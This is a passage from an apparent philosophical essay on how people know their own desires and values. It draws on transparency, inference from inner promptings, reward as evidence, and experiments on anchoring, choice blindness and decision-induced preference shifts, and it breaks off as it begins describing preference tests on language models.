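In *Knowing What I Want*, Byrne separates two claims about self-knowledge. One is that a person can learn about her own mind in a way that she can't use to learn about anyone else's. The other is that her beliefs about her own mind are more likely to be knowledge than her beliefs about other people's minds. Both seem true of small wants. Jim can tell that he wants a cup of tea without watching himself walk to the kettle, and if he then drinks the tea and looks satisfied, that is evidence he was right. Byrne is less confident about bigger wants, such as whether Jim really wants to run the company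 or stay single forever.

Byrne objects that a scanner is an extra mechanism where ordinary reasoning might be enough. He also doubts that people use a scanner for some mental states and reasoning for others. If they did, we would expect to find someone whose scanner had failed, who could still say what she believed but could only tell that her shin itched by noticing that she was scratching it. Nobody like that seems to exist. This is a good argument against a mixture of methods, but it doesn't rule out a single scanner that detects all mental states.

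Even a perfect scanner might not help Joe much. It could detect a desire for cake and a desire to stay healthy, but neither desire is a ranking of cake against fruit. If his brain stored such a ranking, as Clippy's slot stores its goal, the scanner could read it. If a scanner found no ranking, Joe wouldn't know whether he had no preference or the scanner had missed it.

### Looking at the options

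In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that people often answer questions about their own minds by thinking about the world. If someone asks Joe whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he considers the same things he would if asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this method transparency. It is very reliable for beliefs, because anyone who concludes that a war is coming thereby believes it, even if he is wrong about the war.

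Byrne extends the method to desire by looking for a fact about the options that could play the same part. He first tries "this is the best option", but finds that it fails in two ways. Someone may think an Indian restaurant slightly better than a sushi bar and still want to go to the sushi bar too. Or they may think the Indian restaurant is the best of several bad options, because a tedious companion will take offence if they cancel, and go there without wanting to. Byrne therefore replaces "best" with "desirable", in the sense of pleasant, choice or excellent. If going to the sushi bar is desirable, a person may conclude that they want to go.

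People don't always want what they find desirable. Byrne imagines himself lying miserably on a sofa, knowing that a bike ride by the river would cheer him up but not wanting to go. He thinks people in this state avoid wrongly concluding that they want to go because they also know what they intend. He knows that he intends to stay on the sofa, even though he thinks that staying is neither desirable nor better than cycling, and that nothing would be stopping him if he wanted to cycle. This explanation is plausible, but it means that he can't learn what he wants just by thinking about the ride, because he also needs to know what he intends.

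Joe has the reverse problem, since he wants something he judges to be bad. Roche (2023), in *Introspection, transparency, and desire*, argues that the judgment of desirability has to take everything into account, because nearly every option is attractive in some respect. Learning the tuba would bring more music into Roche's life, but he has no time and a bad back, so he finds it undesirable overall and doesn't want to do it. If Joe judges the cake in the same way, he will find it undesirable. Byrne has a companion rule for such cases, which goes from "this is undesirable" to "I don't want it", so Joe would conclude that he doesn't want the cake while his mouth is watering. He could avoid this by counting the cake as desirable because it is delicious, but then Roche would have to conclude that he wants to learn the tuba because it would bring more music into his life.

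Byrne's account also covers only desire, not preference, as he notes. If Joe decides that cake and fruit are both desirable, he learns that he wants both. To learn which he prefers, he has to weigh pleasure against health. If his wants don't settle how much each matters, as SuperReasoner's didn't at the same counter, studying the cake and the fruit won't tell him which he prefers.

Richard Moran, another philosopher, thinks that a person in this position normally answers by making up her mind. *Knowing What One Wants* (Lawlor, 2009) explains that, on his view, someone who asks whether she wants something ordinarily treats this as the question of whether she should want it. She considers the reasons, reaches a verdict, and knows the desire because she has just formed or re-formed it. If she doesn't know what she wants, she hasn't made up her mind. This account suits a preference gap well,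 since deciding closes the gap. It is less helpful for wants that a person already has and doesn't approve of. Moran allows that someone might learn from her therapist that she wants revenge, but if she sees no reason for revenge, he thinks she knows her desire only as she might know somebody else's.

Webber (2016) objects that Moran's account can apply to desire only if people already have some other way of knowing their desires. For that other way, Webber turns to Jean-Paul Sartre, who held that people have direct access to their desires. Joe's case supports at least the objection. He can't decide what to do about a craving unless he knows he has it, and he can't learn that from his judgment that fruit is better.

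### Reading one's own feelings

Joe could also infer his values from his own behaviour, as an observer would. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people often learn their attitudes this way, particularly when their feelings are faint. A man who notices that he takes cake most days may conclude that he likes it. But any behaviour is compatible with any goal, given a suitable account of how the agent turns goals into actions, so Joe can't identify his values from his behaviour alone.

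Lawlor suggests that an agent can learn what it wants from what she calls internal promptings, such as sensations, mental images and snatches of inner speech. Her example is Katherine, a young mother who hears the words "have another" in her head while watching her son sleep, and doesn't know whether they are an answer or a question. Over the following weeks, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn, and feels what may be envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy. She tries saying to herself, "I think I want another," to see whether she resists. Then she notices that the child she imagines is always just like her son, so perhaps she wants to relive his infancy rather than have another child.

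Katherine is looking for the cause of her imaginings when she asks "Why do I keep thinking about this?", which is a different question from whether another child would be a good idea. Lawlor gives two signs that Katherine has found the right answer. The desire should explain why the images keep coming back, and accepting it should change them. Her envy turns into anticipation, and she starts asking how they might manage to have a child instead of whether she wants one. *What Do You Really Want?*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, uses Katherine as an example of knowledge that a person infers from evidence about herself. The philosopher Quassim Cassam defends this view more generally and counts dreams and passing thoughts as evidence alongside behaviour.

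This method can find wants that transparency misses. Joe can notice the craving and infer a desire for cake, whatever he thinks of cake. It can also show him that two of his desires conflict. Lawlor observes that people seldom stop there. Someone who says "I want it and I don't" is soon asked, by herself or others, "Well, which do you want more?" But the pressure to answer doesn't show that there is an answer, and Lawlor admits that some people cling to the first answer they think of because not knowing makes them anxious.

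Lawlor's signs have a similar weakness. She argues that Katherine is discovering a desire, partly because it feels to Katherine as if there is a fact about whether she wants a second child. Suppose instead that Katherine had only a confused mix of memories and pangs, and that saying "I want another child" turned them into a desire. The statement would still make sense of her earlier imaginings, and her envy would still give way to plans. The philosopher Charles Taylor thinks something like this usually happens, at least with emotions, because putting a feeling into words helps shape it. Lawlor's signs are therefore good evidence that Katherine now wants another child, but much weaker evidence that she wanted one before she asked herself.

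### Disgust as evidence

In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, John Wentworth and David Lorell apply a more exact version of this idea to values. They note that people seem to learn about their values from experience, even though no fact about the outside world seems to imply what anyone should value. They propose that reward signals, such as pleasure and disgust, are the missing evidence, and that a person uses them to update her beliefs about her values much as she uses what she sees to update her beliefs about the weather.

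Their diner reasoned this way when he partly discounted his disgust at escamoles, the ant larvae he had enjoyed eating. Ordinary facts can also change his estimate of the dish. If someone tells him that escamoles are very healthy, he feels no thrill, but he raises his estimate because he already believes that he values health.

Discounting the disgust is an example of what statisticians call explaining away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the diner starts with a probability of 0.30 that his values oppose the dish and 0.50 that an insect reflex fires when he pictures the larvae. The two are independent, either is enough to cause disgust, and nothing else causes it.

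| Do his values oppose the dish? | Does the reflex fire? | Probability | Disgust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.15 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0.15 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 0.35 | Yes |
| No | No | 0.35 | No |

When he feels disgust, he can rule out the last row. The remaining rows add up to 0.65, and those in which his values oppose the dish add up to 0.30, so the probability that his values oppose it rises to 0.30 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.46. If he then learns that the reflex fired, only the first and third rows remain, and the probability falls to 0.15 ÷ 0.50, or 0.30, which is what it was before he felt disgust. If he had learned instead that the reflex did not fire, he would have been certain that his values opposed the dish.

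In this version the reflex cancels the evidence completely, because it always causes disgust when it fires. If each cause produced disgust only 80% of the time, independently of the other, the same steps would raise his probability from 0.30 to about 0.49 and then lower it to about 0.34. Some of the evidence would remain, which is closer to the partial correction that Wentworth and Lorell describe.

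Explaining away the disgust returns the diner to roughly what he believed about his values before he felt it. Any belief that they favour escamoles has to rest on other evidence. Explaining away also assumes that he can tell a reflex from a value. Another diner might regard his horror of eating insects as part of who he is, and he would count the same feeling as evidence of his values. The arithmetic doesn't settle which of them is right. As with Alice at the poker table, someone has to decide which inner states count as wants.

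### The sadist's pleasure

A reader of the essay described a sadist who feels pleasure whenever he hurts someone but avoids hurting people because he doesn't endorse it. If reward is evidence of value, his pleasure seems to show that he values cruelty. The reader suggested that he may value cruelty but have other values that outweigh it.

In their reply, Wentworth and Lorell clarify that the sadist's pleasure could come from valuing other people's pain or from a hardwired response. Once he is fairly sure that he has the hardwired response, he can learn little about his values from the pleasure, just as the diner could learn little from the disgust.

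If cruelty is one of his values, he gives up something he cares about each time he holds back, but if the pleasure comes only from a reflex, he gives up only the pleasure. The reply explains how he can enjoy cruelty without valuing it, but not how he knows that he rejects it. If he began with a probability of 0.30 that he valued other people's pain, explaining the pleasure away would leave it at about 0.30. To lower that probability, he needs evidence that he doesn't value it, such as the distress he feels when he thinks about his victims. He also needs a reason to treat that distress as a sign of his values, since it might be a hardwired response too.

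### Signals that mislead

de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, reaches a similar view from the theory of reinforcement learning, which models how agents learn from reward. In one standard rule, an animal keeps an estimate V of how good each situation is, and corrects it by the error

δ = reward signal + V(next situation) − V(present situation).

If a mouse hears a sound, expects nothing, and then gets cheese worth 1, its prediction error is 1. The mouse raises its estimate of the sound's value by 1, so it now expects something good when it hears the sound.

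The standard theory uses the reward signal both to teach the animal and to define what it is trying to get. On that theory, the best possible life is one spent pressing a button that maximises the signal. De Font-Reaulx separates the two roles by treating reward signals as evidence about "basic value", the quantity that a mind represents and pursues, in the way that signals from the retina are evidence about how far away things are. Pressing the button then creates misleading evidence, as an optical illusion does, and someone who knows where the evidence came from can disregard it.

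An agent that learns this way will end up with accurate estimates if its signals are right on average and certain other conditions hold. But the signals may be wrong on average. In de Font-Reaulx's example, healthy eating matters but the signal tracks sugar. Suppose a doughnut is really worth −1 to someone, but its sugar gives him a signal of +1 each time he eats one. The more doughnuts he eats, the closer his estimate gets to +1. He can correct it by reasoning, as people do when they read that a doughnut has 600 calories and want it less. But he must already believe that health matters to him, and he can't have learned that from a signal that tracks sugar.

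De Font-Reaulx doesn't claim that anything in the world makes an agent's estimates of value correct. He imagines Kurt, who pursues holiness. A psychologist could explain everything Kurt does by what Kurt thinks is holy, even if nothing is holy. If Joe is like Kurt, he could handle his evidence perfectly and there could still be no fact that makes his estimates correct.

### Values as fictional characters

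Wentworth and Lorell take up that problem in a later essay, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. They describe a television showing a computer-generated object, the "squirgle", which exists nowhere else. A viewer can still discover a scratch on it, or predict that a shiny spot will be there later. The squirgle is real to the extent that describing the video as many views of one object is simpler than describing each image separately. They think a person's values are real in the same sense, to the extent that one consistent way of valuing things compactly describes many of her reward signals. They add that someone's reward signals might turn out to have no such description, and that a sceptic about her values would then be right.

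The comparison distinguishes a change in a person's values from a change in her beliefs about them. If her reward signals are consistently different after she has children, her values have changed. If she thought she wanted power, and then finds that she can't bear to mistreat others to get it, her values may have been the same throughout. That depends on whether she would have felt the same squeamishness earlier.

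One comment on the essay describes rats that dislike salt until they are short of it, then seek it out. We could say that their values changed, or that they always valued keeping their bodies in balance. By the essay's test, the better description is the one that accounts for the whole series of signals most simply. Joe could apply this test to his own moods. If his craving at the counter and his regret at the mirror both follow from one steady concern, he has discovered what he values. If no short description covers both, his beliefs about his values in this area may not refer to any single set of values.

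Fiction also leaves some questions without answers. The Harry Potter books establish that Harry has a scar but not how many hairs he has, and rereading them won't reveal the number. Another comment makes a related point about gases. Estimating a gas's temperature from the speeds of its particles leaves a small range of possible temperatures, even when every speed is known. Similarly, a complete record of Joe's pleasures and regrets might show that he values both health and enjoyment but still allow a range of weights between them.

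The essay is less convincing about which signals to trust. It compares a drug rush to a television screen that goes half blue. The viewer concludes that the set is faulty, not that half of the object on screen has turned into a blue square. But a commenter points out that some people say a drug hijacks their reward system, while others say they love it. He thinks the difference is whether the idea of themselves pursuing the drug seems good to them. If he is right, people decide which signals are faulty partly by using what they already approve of.

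Another reader imagined someone who loses all her reward signals and gets a device for programming new ones. She would probably try to restore her old pleasures and dislikes from memory, so her beliefs about her values would produce the evidence for them. The reply is that this is like restoring a database from a backup, which is unusual and doesn't stop the database from being the normal source of the information. This comparison works if she copies her old responses faithfully. But if she decided to enjoy mathematics a little more than she used to, her new pleasure wouldn't be evidence that she had valued it that much before.

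### Values in the questions one asks

A person might also keep a value that doesn't show up as pleasure or disgust. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz describes Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. She no longer believes in the rule against mixing meat and dairy, and her feelings have changed to match. But when she plans lunch, she asks herself, "Should I have meat or dairy?" She might eat a different meal if she asked whether to have something spicy. Aronowitz argues that this way of dividing up the options is part of what Masha values, so Masha is ambivalent about her old religion.

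Aronowitz argues that the division is more than a tool for getting what the agent values, because people's divisions have many other sources, including language and upbringing. In a 2018 study by Johannes Gerwien and Christiane von Stutterheim, French speakers watching videos tended to mark a new event when someone changed direction, while German speakers did not. Verbs of motion in the two languages differ in a similar way. By contrast, a robot's map of a hedge maze could be only a tool. Designers who want the robot to get out quickly could choose the map that leads to the best routes, after allowing for the effort of using it, and the map would then follow entirely from their goal.

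This evidence shows that how people divide their options doesn't depend only on what they currently want, but it doesn't show that those divisions contain values. A French speaker doesn't care about turning just because she notices turns. Aronowitz knows of no study that tests whether people's former values persist in how they divide their options. If Masha felt slightly uneasy when she put cheese on a burger, it would be more natural to say that part of her still cared, but the evidence would then be the feeling rather than how she divides her options. Without that feeling, her question about lunch may be only a habit.

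If Aronowitz is right, though, Masha has two ways to become consistent. She could stop thinking in terms of meat and dairy, or she could take her habit as a reason to care about the rule again. Aronowitz gives a second example, Zaid, who has no interest in birds but spends so much time with his bird-loving brother that he starts to sort the world as his brother does. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring about birds, and calls it a way of learning values, but is unsure whether that verdict is intuitive. But before Zaid spent time with his brother, his values seem to have included nothing about birds for him to learn.

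### Reading a goal into the past

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen goes further and suggests that people make many of their values in roughly this way. In *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (tsvibt, 2022), he proposes that a person looks back at what she has done, asks what a coherent agent who did those things would have been trying to achieve, and adopts the answer as a goal. Her behaviour then becomes more consistent with that goal, which gives her more behaviour to interpret. The process can start from reflexes and inborn interests that have no particular aim. For example, she might help a neighbour because he asked, take this as a sign that she cares about him, and then start to care about him.

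Bem and Benson-Tilsen each describe an observer who looks at past behaviour, but Bem's observer only tries to describe an attitude, while Benson-Tilsen's also creates one. Wentworth and Lorell's proposal differs from Benson-Tilsen's because it treats values as a summary of a person's reward signals, not of her behaviour.

An agent's past choices rarely point to one goal. Suppose the traveller has been to New York three times, and on each trip she got a cheap flight, visited a museum and stayed with her brother. A coherent agent could have made those trips to save money, to see art or to be with family, so her past gives her no reason to pick one goal over the others. When her brother moves to Los Angeles, these goals lead to different trips. She will go to New York if she has come to think of herself as an art lover, or to Los Angeles if she thinks of herself as a devoted sister, and either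 trip will look like further proof that she was right about herself.

Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that his hypothesis leaves open how people choose among interpretations. He gives the example of snakes, which infants find especially interesting and many adults fear. Children might notice how closely they watch snakes and conclude that snakes are dangerous, but they could as easily conclude that snakes are good to eat. Infants also stare at human faces, yet they don't generally grow up to fear them. He asks what the hypothesis would fail to explain.

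He also admits that his hypothesis is hard to test. People who have agreed to put a small sign in their garden are more likely to agree later to a big ugly one with a similar message, as we would expect if they had concluded that the cause mattered to them. But sometimes the opposite happens, and people who have done something good feel free to do something worse. He suggests one way to distinguish his hypothesis from the idea that people only pretend to have values to impress others. Someone who has really adopted a goal should still pursue it when nobody is watching, although so should someone who had the goal all along.

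A reader proposed a harder test, looking for people who pursue a goal that neither their own past nor the people around them would have suggested. The reader thought imitation could explain a first courtship. Benson-Tilsen answered that even without imitation, someone might notice that he feels good around a person and keeps seeking her out, and build the goal from that. This may be true, but it leaves little that could count against the hypothesis.

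The idea that people acquire their values by interpreting their past actions is more plausible for some values than for most. People do form commitments this way, and in experiments on choice blindness they even explain choices they never made. But someone can also look back on ten years in a career, see what goal would make sense of them, and feel no wish to pursue it. That reaction would be hard to understand if people simply adopted whatever goal fitted their past.

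### Finding a value or making one

Katherine may end up wanting a second child whether she found the desire or made it, so her present state can't show which she did. That depends on what would have happened if she had told herself "I don't want another child" and tried to live by it. If she had kept feeling pangs of envy and returning to the question, she had a desire that her answer didn't change, and she could have been wrong about it. If she would have settled just as comfortably into either answer, there was no fact about which she preferred until she gave one.

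A value that someone discovers should therefore explain reactions she had before she thought of it, and predict reactions she hasn't had yet. She should also reach the same value from different starting points. If the traveller already loved art, a good museum in Los Angeles should please her even in a month when she thinks of herself mainly as a sister. She should feel that pleasure only after she starts to call herself an art lover if she made the value by interpreting her trips to New York.

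People can rarely make this comparison in full. Katherine, for example, can't both have the child and not have it. Trying out an answer may also change the feelings she is using to test it. She can still make part of the comparison. In Lawlor's example, she keeps the old baby clothes for a while, as someone who wanted another child would. She could also spend some weeks acting as though her family were complete, and see whether the words "have another" come back.

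## Experiments on whether reports and choices track stable preferences

An experimenter can test whether people have stable preferences by randomly dividing them into two groups, giving each group a different starting point, and asking everyone the same question. The two groups should give similar answers if people already know what they want, but their answers may differ if people work them out on the spot. Someone unsure whether she wants another child can't run this comparison on herself, because she can't start both from the idea that she does and from the idea that she doesn't.

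### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product. They had a reason to answer honestly, since either answer could lead to a real purchase.

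The table shows what the students with the lowest and highest fifths of the numbers offered on average.

| Product | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Ordinary wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

Offers rose with the number for all six products, though the averages are rough because each fifth contains only about eleven people. More than 95% of the students still priced the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the ordinary one, so any one student's prices looked sensible. The oddity appears only when the groups are compared. Students with high numbers offered more than twice as much for the ordinary wine as students with low numbers offered for the rare one.

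Ariely and colleagues suggest that a shopper has a range of acceptable prices instead of a single figure. In their example, the range is $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and $10 to $50 for a rare one. At $25, she might accept or refuse either bottle. But once she agrees to pay $25 for the ordinary wine, she will offer more than that for the rare one, because she knows it is better. Her later answers therefore follow from a first answer that was partly arbitrary.

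A range like this is a gap in the shopper's preferences, measured in money. She prefers the wine to $5 and $30 to the wine, but she doesn't rank the wine against $20. If she remembered and kept to her earlier answers, she could still pass Samuelson's consistency test, even though her social security number had influenced her prices.

The students may also have been unsure what the products were like, or what they cost in the shops. To remove that doubt, the same researchers played a high-pitched scream through headphones to 132 people, most of them students. They asked some people whether they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and asked the rest neither question. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. A computer drew a random price each time, and anyone who had asked for less heard the sound and received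 the computer's price, so nobody could gain by overstating or understating the payment they would accept.

People asked for an average of 59.60 cents after the 50-cent question, 39.82 cents after the 10-cent question, and 43.87 cents when they were asked neither. They had just heard the sound, and it has no market price, so they had little left to find out except how much they minded it.

### How strong the effect is

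Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the sound experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The students asked for 25.20 cents on average after the high anchor and 19.60 after the low one, a difference of about 29%, compared with about 50% in the original. If anchors had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about a quarter of the time. The result also depended on a step copied from the original analysis, which counted any answer above 100 cents as 101. Without that step, the low-anchor group asked for slightly more than the high-anchor group.

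Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the replication was too imprecise to count against the original. Nearly half the answers in Bologna were 10 cents or less, so a low anchor could do little to reduce them. The length of the sound also made less difference in Bologna, and relative to that difference, the anchoring effect was about as large as in the original. As Simonsohn and his colleagues argue, the replication is compatible with a sizeable effect, but it is also compatible with no effect. Nobody can reanalyse the original sound experiment, because its data are lost.

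Other evidence points to a real effect that is smaller than the first studies suggested. Maniadis also co-wrote a meta-analysis of 53 studies, which found that anchors have a moderate effect on the prices people name. The effect was larger when the anchors weren't random, perhaps because people treat a suggested price as a hint about what something is worth. Individual results vary a good deal. A replication attempt by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Maniadis, quoted in the post *Replicating anchoring effects*, found very weak effects for common goods. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes the earlier findings about preferences as inconsistent, unlike the strong effects in classic anchoring tasks, such as guessing how many African countries belong to the United Nations. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which pools 2,601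 results on judgments of all kinds, finds a large effect even after allowing for publication bias, but this is weak evidence about prices in particular.

The size of the effect matters for self-knowledge. If a random number can triple what a student offers for a keyboard, she has hardly any idea what it is worth to her in dollars, but if it changes her offer by only a quarter, she has a fairly good idea. The replications make the second case more likely. In either case, she can still know that she would rather have the keyboard than the trackball.

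### Paying for a poem or being paid to hear it

In Mark Twain's novel, Tom Sawyer gets his friends to trade him their belongings for a turn at whitewashing a fence by acting as if it were a treat. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) asked if people can be unsure whether an experience is good at all, as well as how good it is.

Researchers told 146 students at Berkeley that their professor would soon give a 15-minute reading of Walt Whitman's poetry. They asked about half the students whether they would pay $2 to attend, and the rest whether they would attend if they were paid $2. Only 3% would have paid, while 59% would have come for the money. All the students then learned that the reading was free. Of those who had been asked about paying, 35% were interested in coming, compared with 8% of those who had been asked about being paid.

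In a second experiment, with 164 MIT students, those who had considered paying then offered money for readings of one, three and six minutes, while those who had considered being paid asked for money. Both groups named larger sums for longer readings. This looks like the pattern in the wine prices, where orderly answers followed an arbitrary start. But the researchers asked the second group for the smallest payment they would accept, which made it awkward for students to say they would happily pay.

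The third experiment avoids this problem. The professor first read aloud for about a minute so that the students knew what to expect. Each student then answered a question about either paying to attend or being paid to attend, depending on whether the last digit of her social security number was even or odd. Both questions were printed on the same page, so she could see that the choice was random and could not infer anything from it about the quality of the reading. Afterwards everyone worked through the same list of prices, from receiving $10 to paying $10. Among those who had considered paying, 49% would attend for free, compared with 9% of those who had considered being paid. On average, students wanted to be paid $1.13 in the first group and $4.46 in the second.

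If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 40% of such students would go to a free reading after one question and stay away after the other. This share can't be more than 58%, the sum of the two percentages, so at least 42% would give the same answer either way. These limits are approximate because there were only 81 students, but they suggest that many students knew whether they wanted to hear their professor recite Whitman and that many others didn't.

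Ignorance of the poem probably does not explain why some students' answers changed, because those students had just heard some of it. More plausibly, they could see something to enjoy and something to endure, and the question drew their attention to one or the other. Ariely and colleagues chose the reading because it was ambiguous, and they accept that some experiences are plainly good or bad, but they note that marriages, jobs and holidays mix good and bad moments far more than a poetry reading does.

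### Explaining a choice one didn't make

People can be wrong about which option they chose and why. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of the fifteen rounds he used sleight of hand to swap in the other photograph. People noticed no more than 26% of these switches, even counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. When they missed a switch, they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

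The researchers call this choice blindness. In a later study, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had 160 people mark on a questionnaire how far they agreed with moral statements, then secretly reversed the wording of two of them. When the participants discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of the view they had marked.

These experiments are strong evidence against treating a person's reasons as a report of what moved her, since she can fluently explain a choice she never made. They are weaker evidence about the preference itself. Someone may have slightly preferred one of two similar faces, forgotten which one, and trusted the photograph in her hand. Forgetting is a less plausible explanation for the moral questionnaire, because a person with a firm view on government surveillance should notice that she is defending the opposite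 one. If she doesn't notice, either her view was not very firm or she trusted the page more than her memory.

### Ratings that move to fit a decision

Making a decision can also change the preferences that go into it. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, asked 28 students to imagine that they were looking for work. The students rated features of possible jobs, such as a cubicle or a long commute, from −5 to +5, and then chose between two offers. One had a short commute and a private office, but a slightly low salary and little holiday. The other had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The students rated the same features again immediately after choosing and a week later.

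Before the students saw the offers, their ratings already favoured, by an average of 0.41 points, the job they would later choose. By the time they had chosen, this lead had grown to 0.95, but a week later it was 0.10, which was not reliably different from the original 0.41. The importance they gave to the jobs' features, on a scale from 0 to 8, shifted in a similar way. Features that counted against the chosen job fell from 5.7 to 4.57, while those in its favour rose slightly, from 5.7 to 5.9. After a week the ratings were 4.75 and 5.16 respectively, so most of the gap had closed, though the drawbacks had not regained their original importance.

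In a second experiment, 82 students made two such choices and gave their final ratings within about 15 minutes. Three of the four groups returned to roughly their starting point, but the group that had chosen the better-paid job in the first pair did not. Since that group contained 63% of the students, the average lead for the first pair barely fell, from 0.97 to 0.90. Simon and colleagues have no clear explanation. They note that the same kind of shift had faded after a week in the first experiment, but their evidence that it usually fades within minutes is mixed.

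On this account, a person facing a close decision has a real but weak preference, and deliberation exaggerates it until she can choose with confidence. None of the averages showed a preference reversing. Someone who asked the students what they wanted just after they had chosen would correctly learn which option they preferred but overestimate how strongly they preferred it. The same may be true of a person who asks herself what she wants. If the exaggeration has worn off by the time her purchase arrives, she may regret the purchase even though she was right about which option she preferred.

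### Telling a real shift from a statistical one

In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen objected to many experiments of this type. People's ratings contain random error, so a choice can reveal something about their preferences that the first ratings missed. Suppose someone's true liking is 60 out of 100 for crisps and 50 for nuts, but she first rates both at 55. She then chooses the crisps, which she does prefer, and her second ratings are accurate, at 60 and 50. Her ratings have moved ten points apart in favour of the snack she chose, although her preferences haven't changed.

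In one control, some people rate the snacks twice before they choose. Their choice can't have caused a shift between those ratings, so any shift must come from error. Chen and Risen found that the ratings moved apart even in this group. But *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations* (Lee and Holyoak, 2021) cites several later studies in which people who chose after the first rating and before the second showed a larger shift than people who chose after both, and error can't explain that difference.

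Another control is to make people believe in a choice they never made. In a 2014 study, Johansson, Hall and colleagues used the photograph switch to convince people that they had chosen a face they had rejected, and later let them choose between the same two faces again. People became more likely to pick the face they wrongly believed they had chosen. A choice that never happened can't reveal a hidden preference, so the false belief must have caused some of the change. One weakness of this method, noted in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* by Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, is that some participants may notice the trick and not mention it.

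Chen and Risen's explanation doesn't easily account for the fading of the shifts. If the crisps were worth 60 all along, ratings a week after the choice should be as far apart as ratings at the moment of choice, but in the first job experiment the lead almost vanished. Fixed preferences measured with random error wouldn't produce that, although a passing mood that affected both the ratings and the choice would.

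Lee and Holyoak (2021) also examined which ratings change when people choose. Fifty people rated snacks for overall appeal, pleasure and nutrition, before and after choosing between them. The gap in overall ratings shifted by 2.82 points out of 100 in favour of the chosen snacks, and the gap in pleasure ratings by 1.04. The gap in nutrition ratings shifted by only 0.56, which could have been chance. The shifts were larger when the snacks had started with similar ratings. In further experiments, comparing the snacks in other ways, or just thinking about them, produced similar changes, so choosing may not be necessary for the effect.

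Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, divided 178 people into three groups and had two of the groups rate both snacks while choosing, to measure the change as it happened. One of these two groups set the ratings and then clicked on the snack they wanted. Their ratings had moved apart by 4.0 points by the time of the choice, and 2.1 points remained in final ratings at the end of the session. In the other group, the ratings themselves served as the choice, and the figures were 6.5 and 2.2. This second comparison probably overstates the fading, because any random error at the moment of choice would automatically help whichever snack came out ahead. The first comparison has the same problem to a lesser degree. Lee and Holyoak used simulations to check whether error alone could produce their results, and concluded that it couldn't.

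The researchers interpret the shifts as refinement. A person begins with a vague estimate of how much she likes each snack, and thinking about the choice makes the estimate more accurate. Consistent with this, the final ratings predicted people's choices better than the first ones did. When people had first rated two snacks within ten points of each other, about 20% of the time they chose the one they had rated lower and still favoured it in their final ratings. This was more common than a reversal in only the choice or only the final ratings. Refinement explains why some of the shift lasts, but not why the rest disappears, because a more accurate estimate should stay accurate. People seem to have produced the part that fades for the decision, while the part that lasts may be either a discovery of what they already preferred or a new preference.

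### Wants that change between one snack and the next

Zylberberg and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people said how much they would pay, up to $3, for each of 60 snacks, and then made 210 choices between pairs of them. They chose the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time. Apesteguia and Ballester's method would count the other 36% of choices as contradicting the ranking that the prices imply, and it is natural to assume that those choices were mistakes.

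When the same pair of snacks came up twice, people were more likely to choose the same one if the two occasions were close together. Slips should be equally common however much time separates two choices, so people's preferences seemed to be drifting. Zylberberg and colleagues modelled the drift with a simple rule that raises a snack's value by a fixed amount each time someone chooses it and lowers it by the same amount each time they reject it. The best-fitting amount was $0.18 on average, so two snacks that both started at $1.50 would stand at $1.68 and $1.32 after one choice between them. The adjusted values predicted later choices better than the original prices did. They also predicted how long people took to decide, and they more closely matched activity in a brain region associated with value.

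This rule might only be correcting bad initial prices, as in Chen and Risen's objection. If so, it would be estimating each person's fixed values from her choices, and it should do equally well when the choices are processed in reverse order, but it did worse. A second set of snack choices gave the same result, but a third showed no significant difference between the two orders. In the third set, people alternated between choosing the snack they liked more and the one they liked less, which may have disrupted the pattern.

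The rule also doesn't prove that choosing a snack makes people like it more. Someone who picks the salted crisps may already be in the mood for salt, and the mood may last for the next few choices. Zylberberg and colleagues built a model in which thoughts about a snack carry over from one choice to the next, and it reproduced the main results. They can't tell for certain whether the values change while people are deciding or afterwards.

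Some apparent errors may therefore be accurate reports of preferences that have changed. That would make it harder to recover one ranking from the whole session, since the participant may have held several in turn. She may still know quite well what she wants now, and be wrong only in expecting to want it twenty minutes later.

### The same tests on language models

Researchers have run similar tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which are trained first to predict text and then to answer questions. They are convenient to test because a researcher can ask a model the same question thousands of times in fresh conversations, so earlier answers cannot influence later ones.

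In *Utility Engineering*, a paper from 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues presented a range of models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, with pairs of outcomes and required them to pick one. They represented the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², which gives

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) ÷ √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

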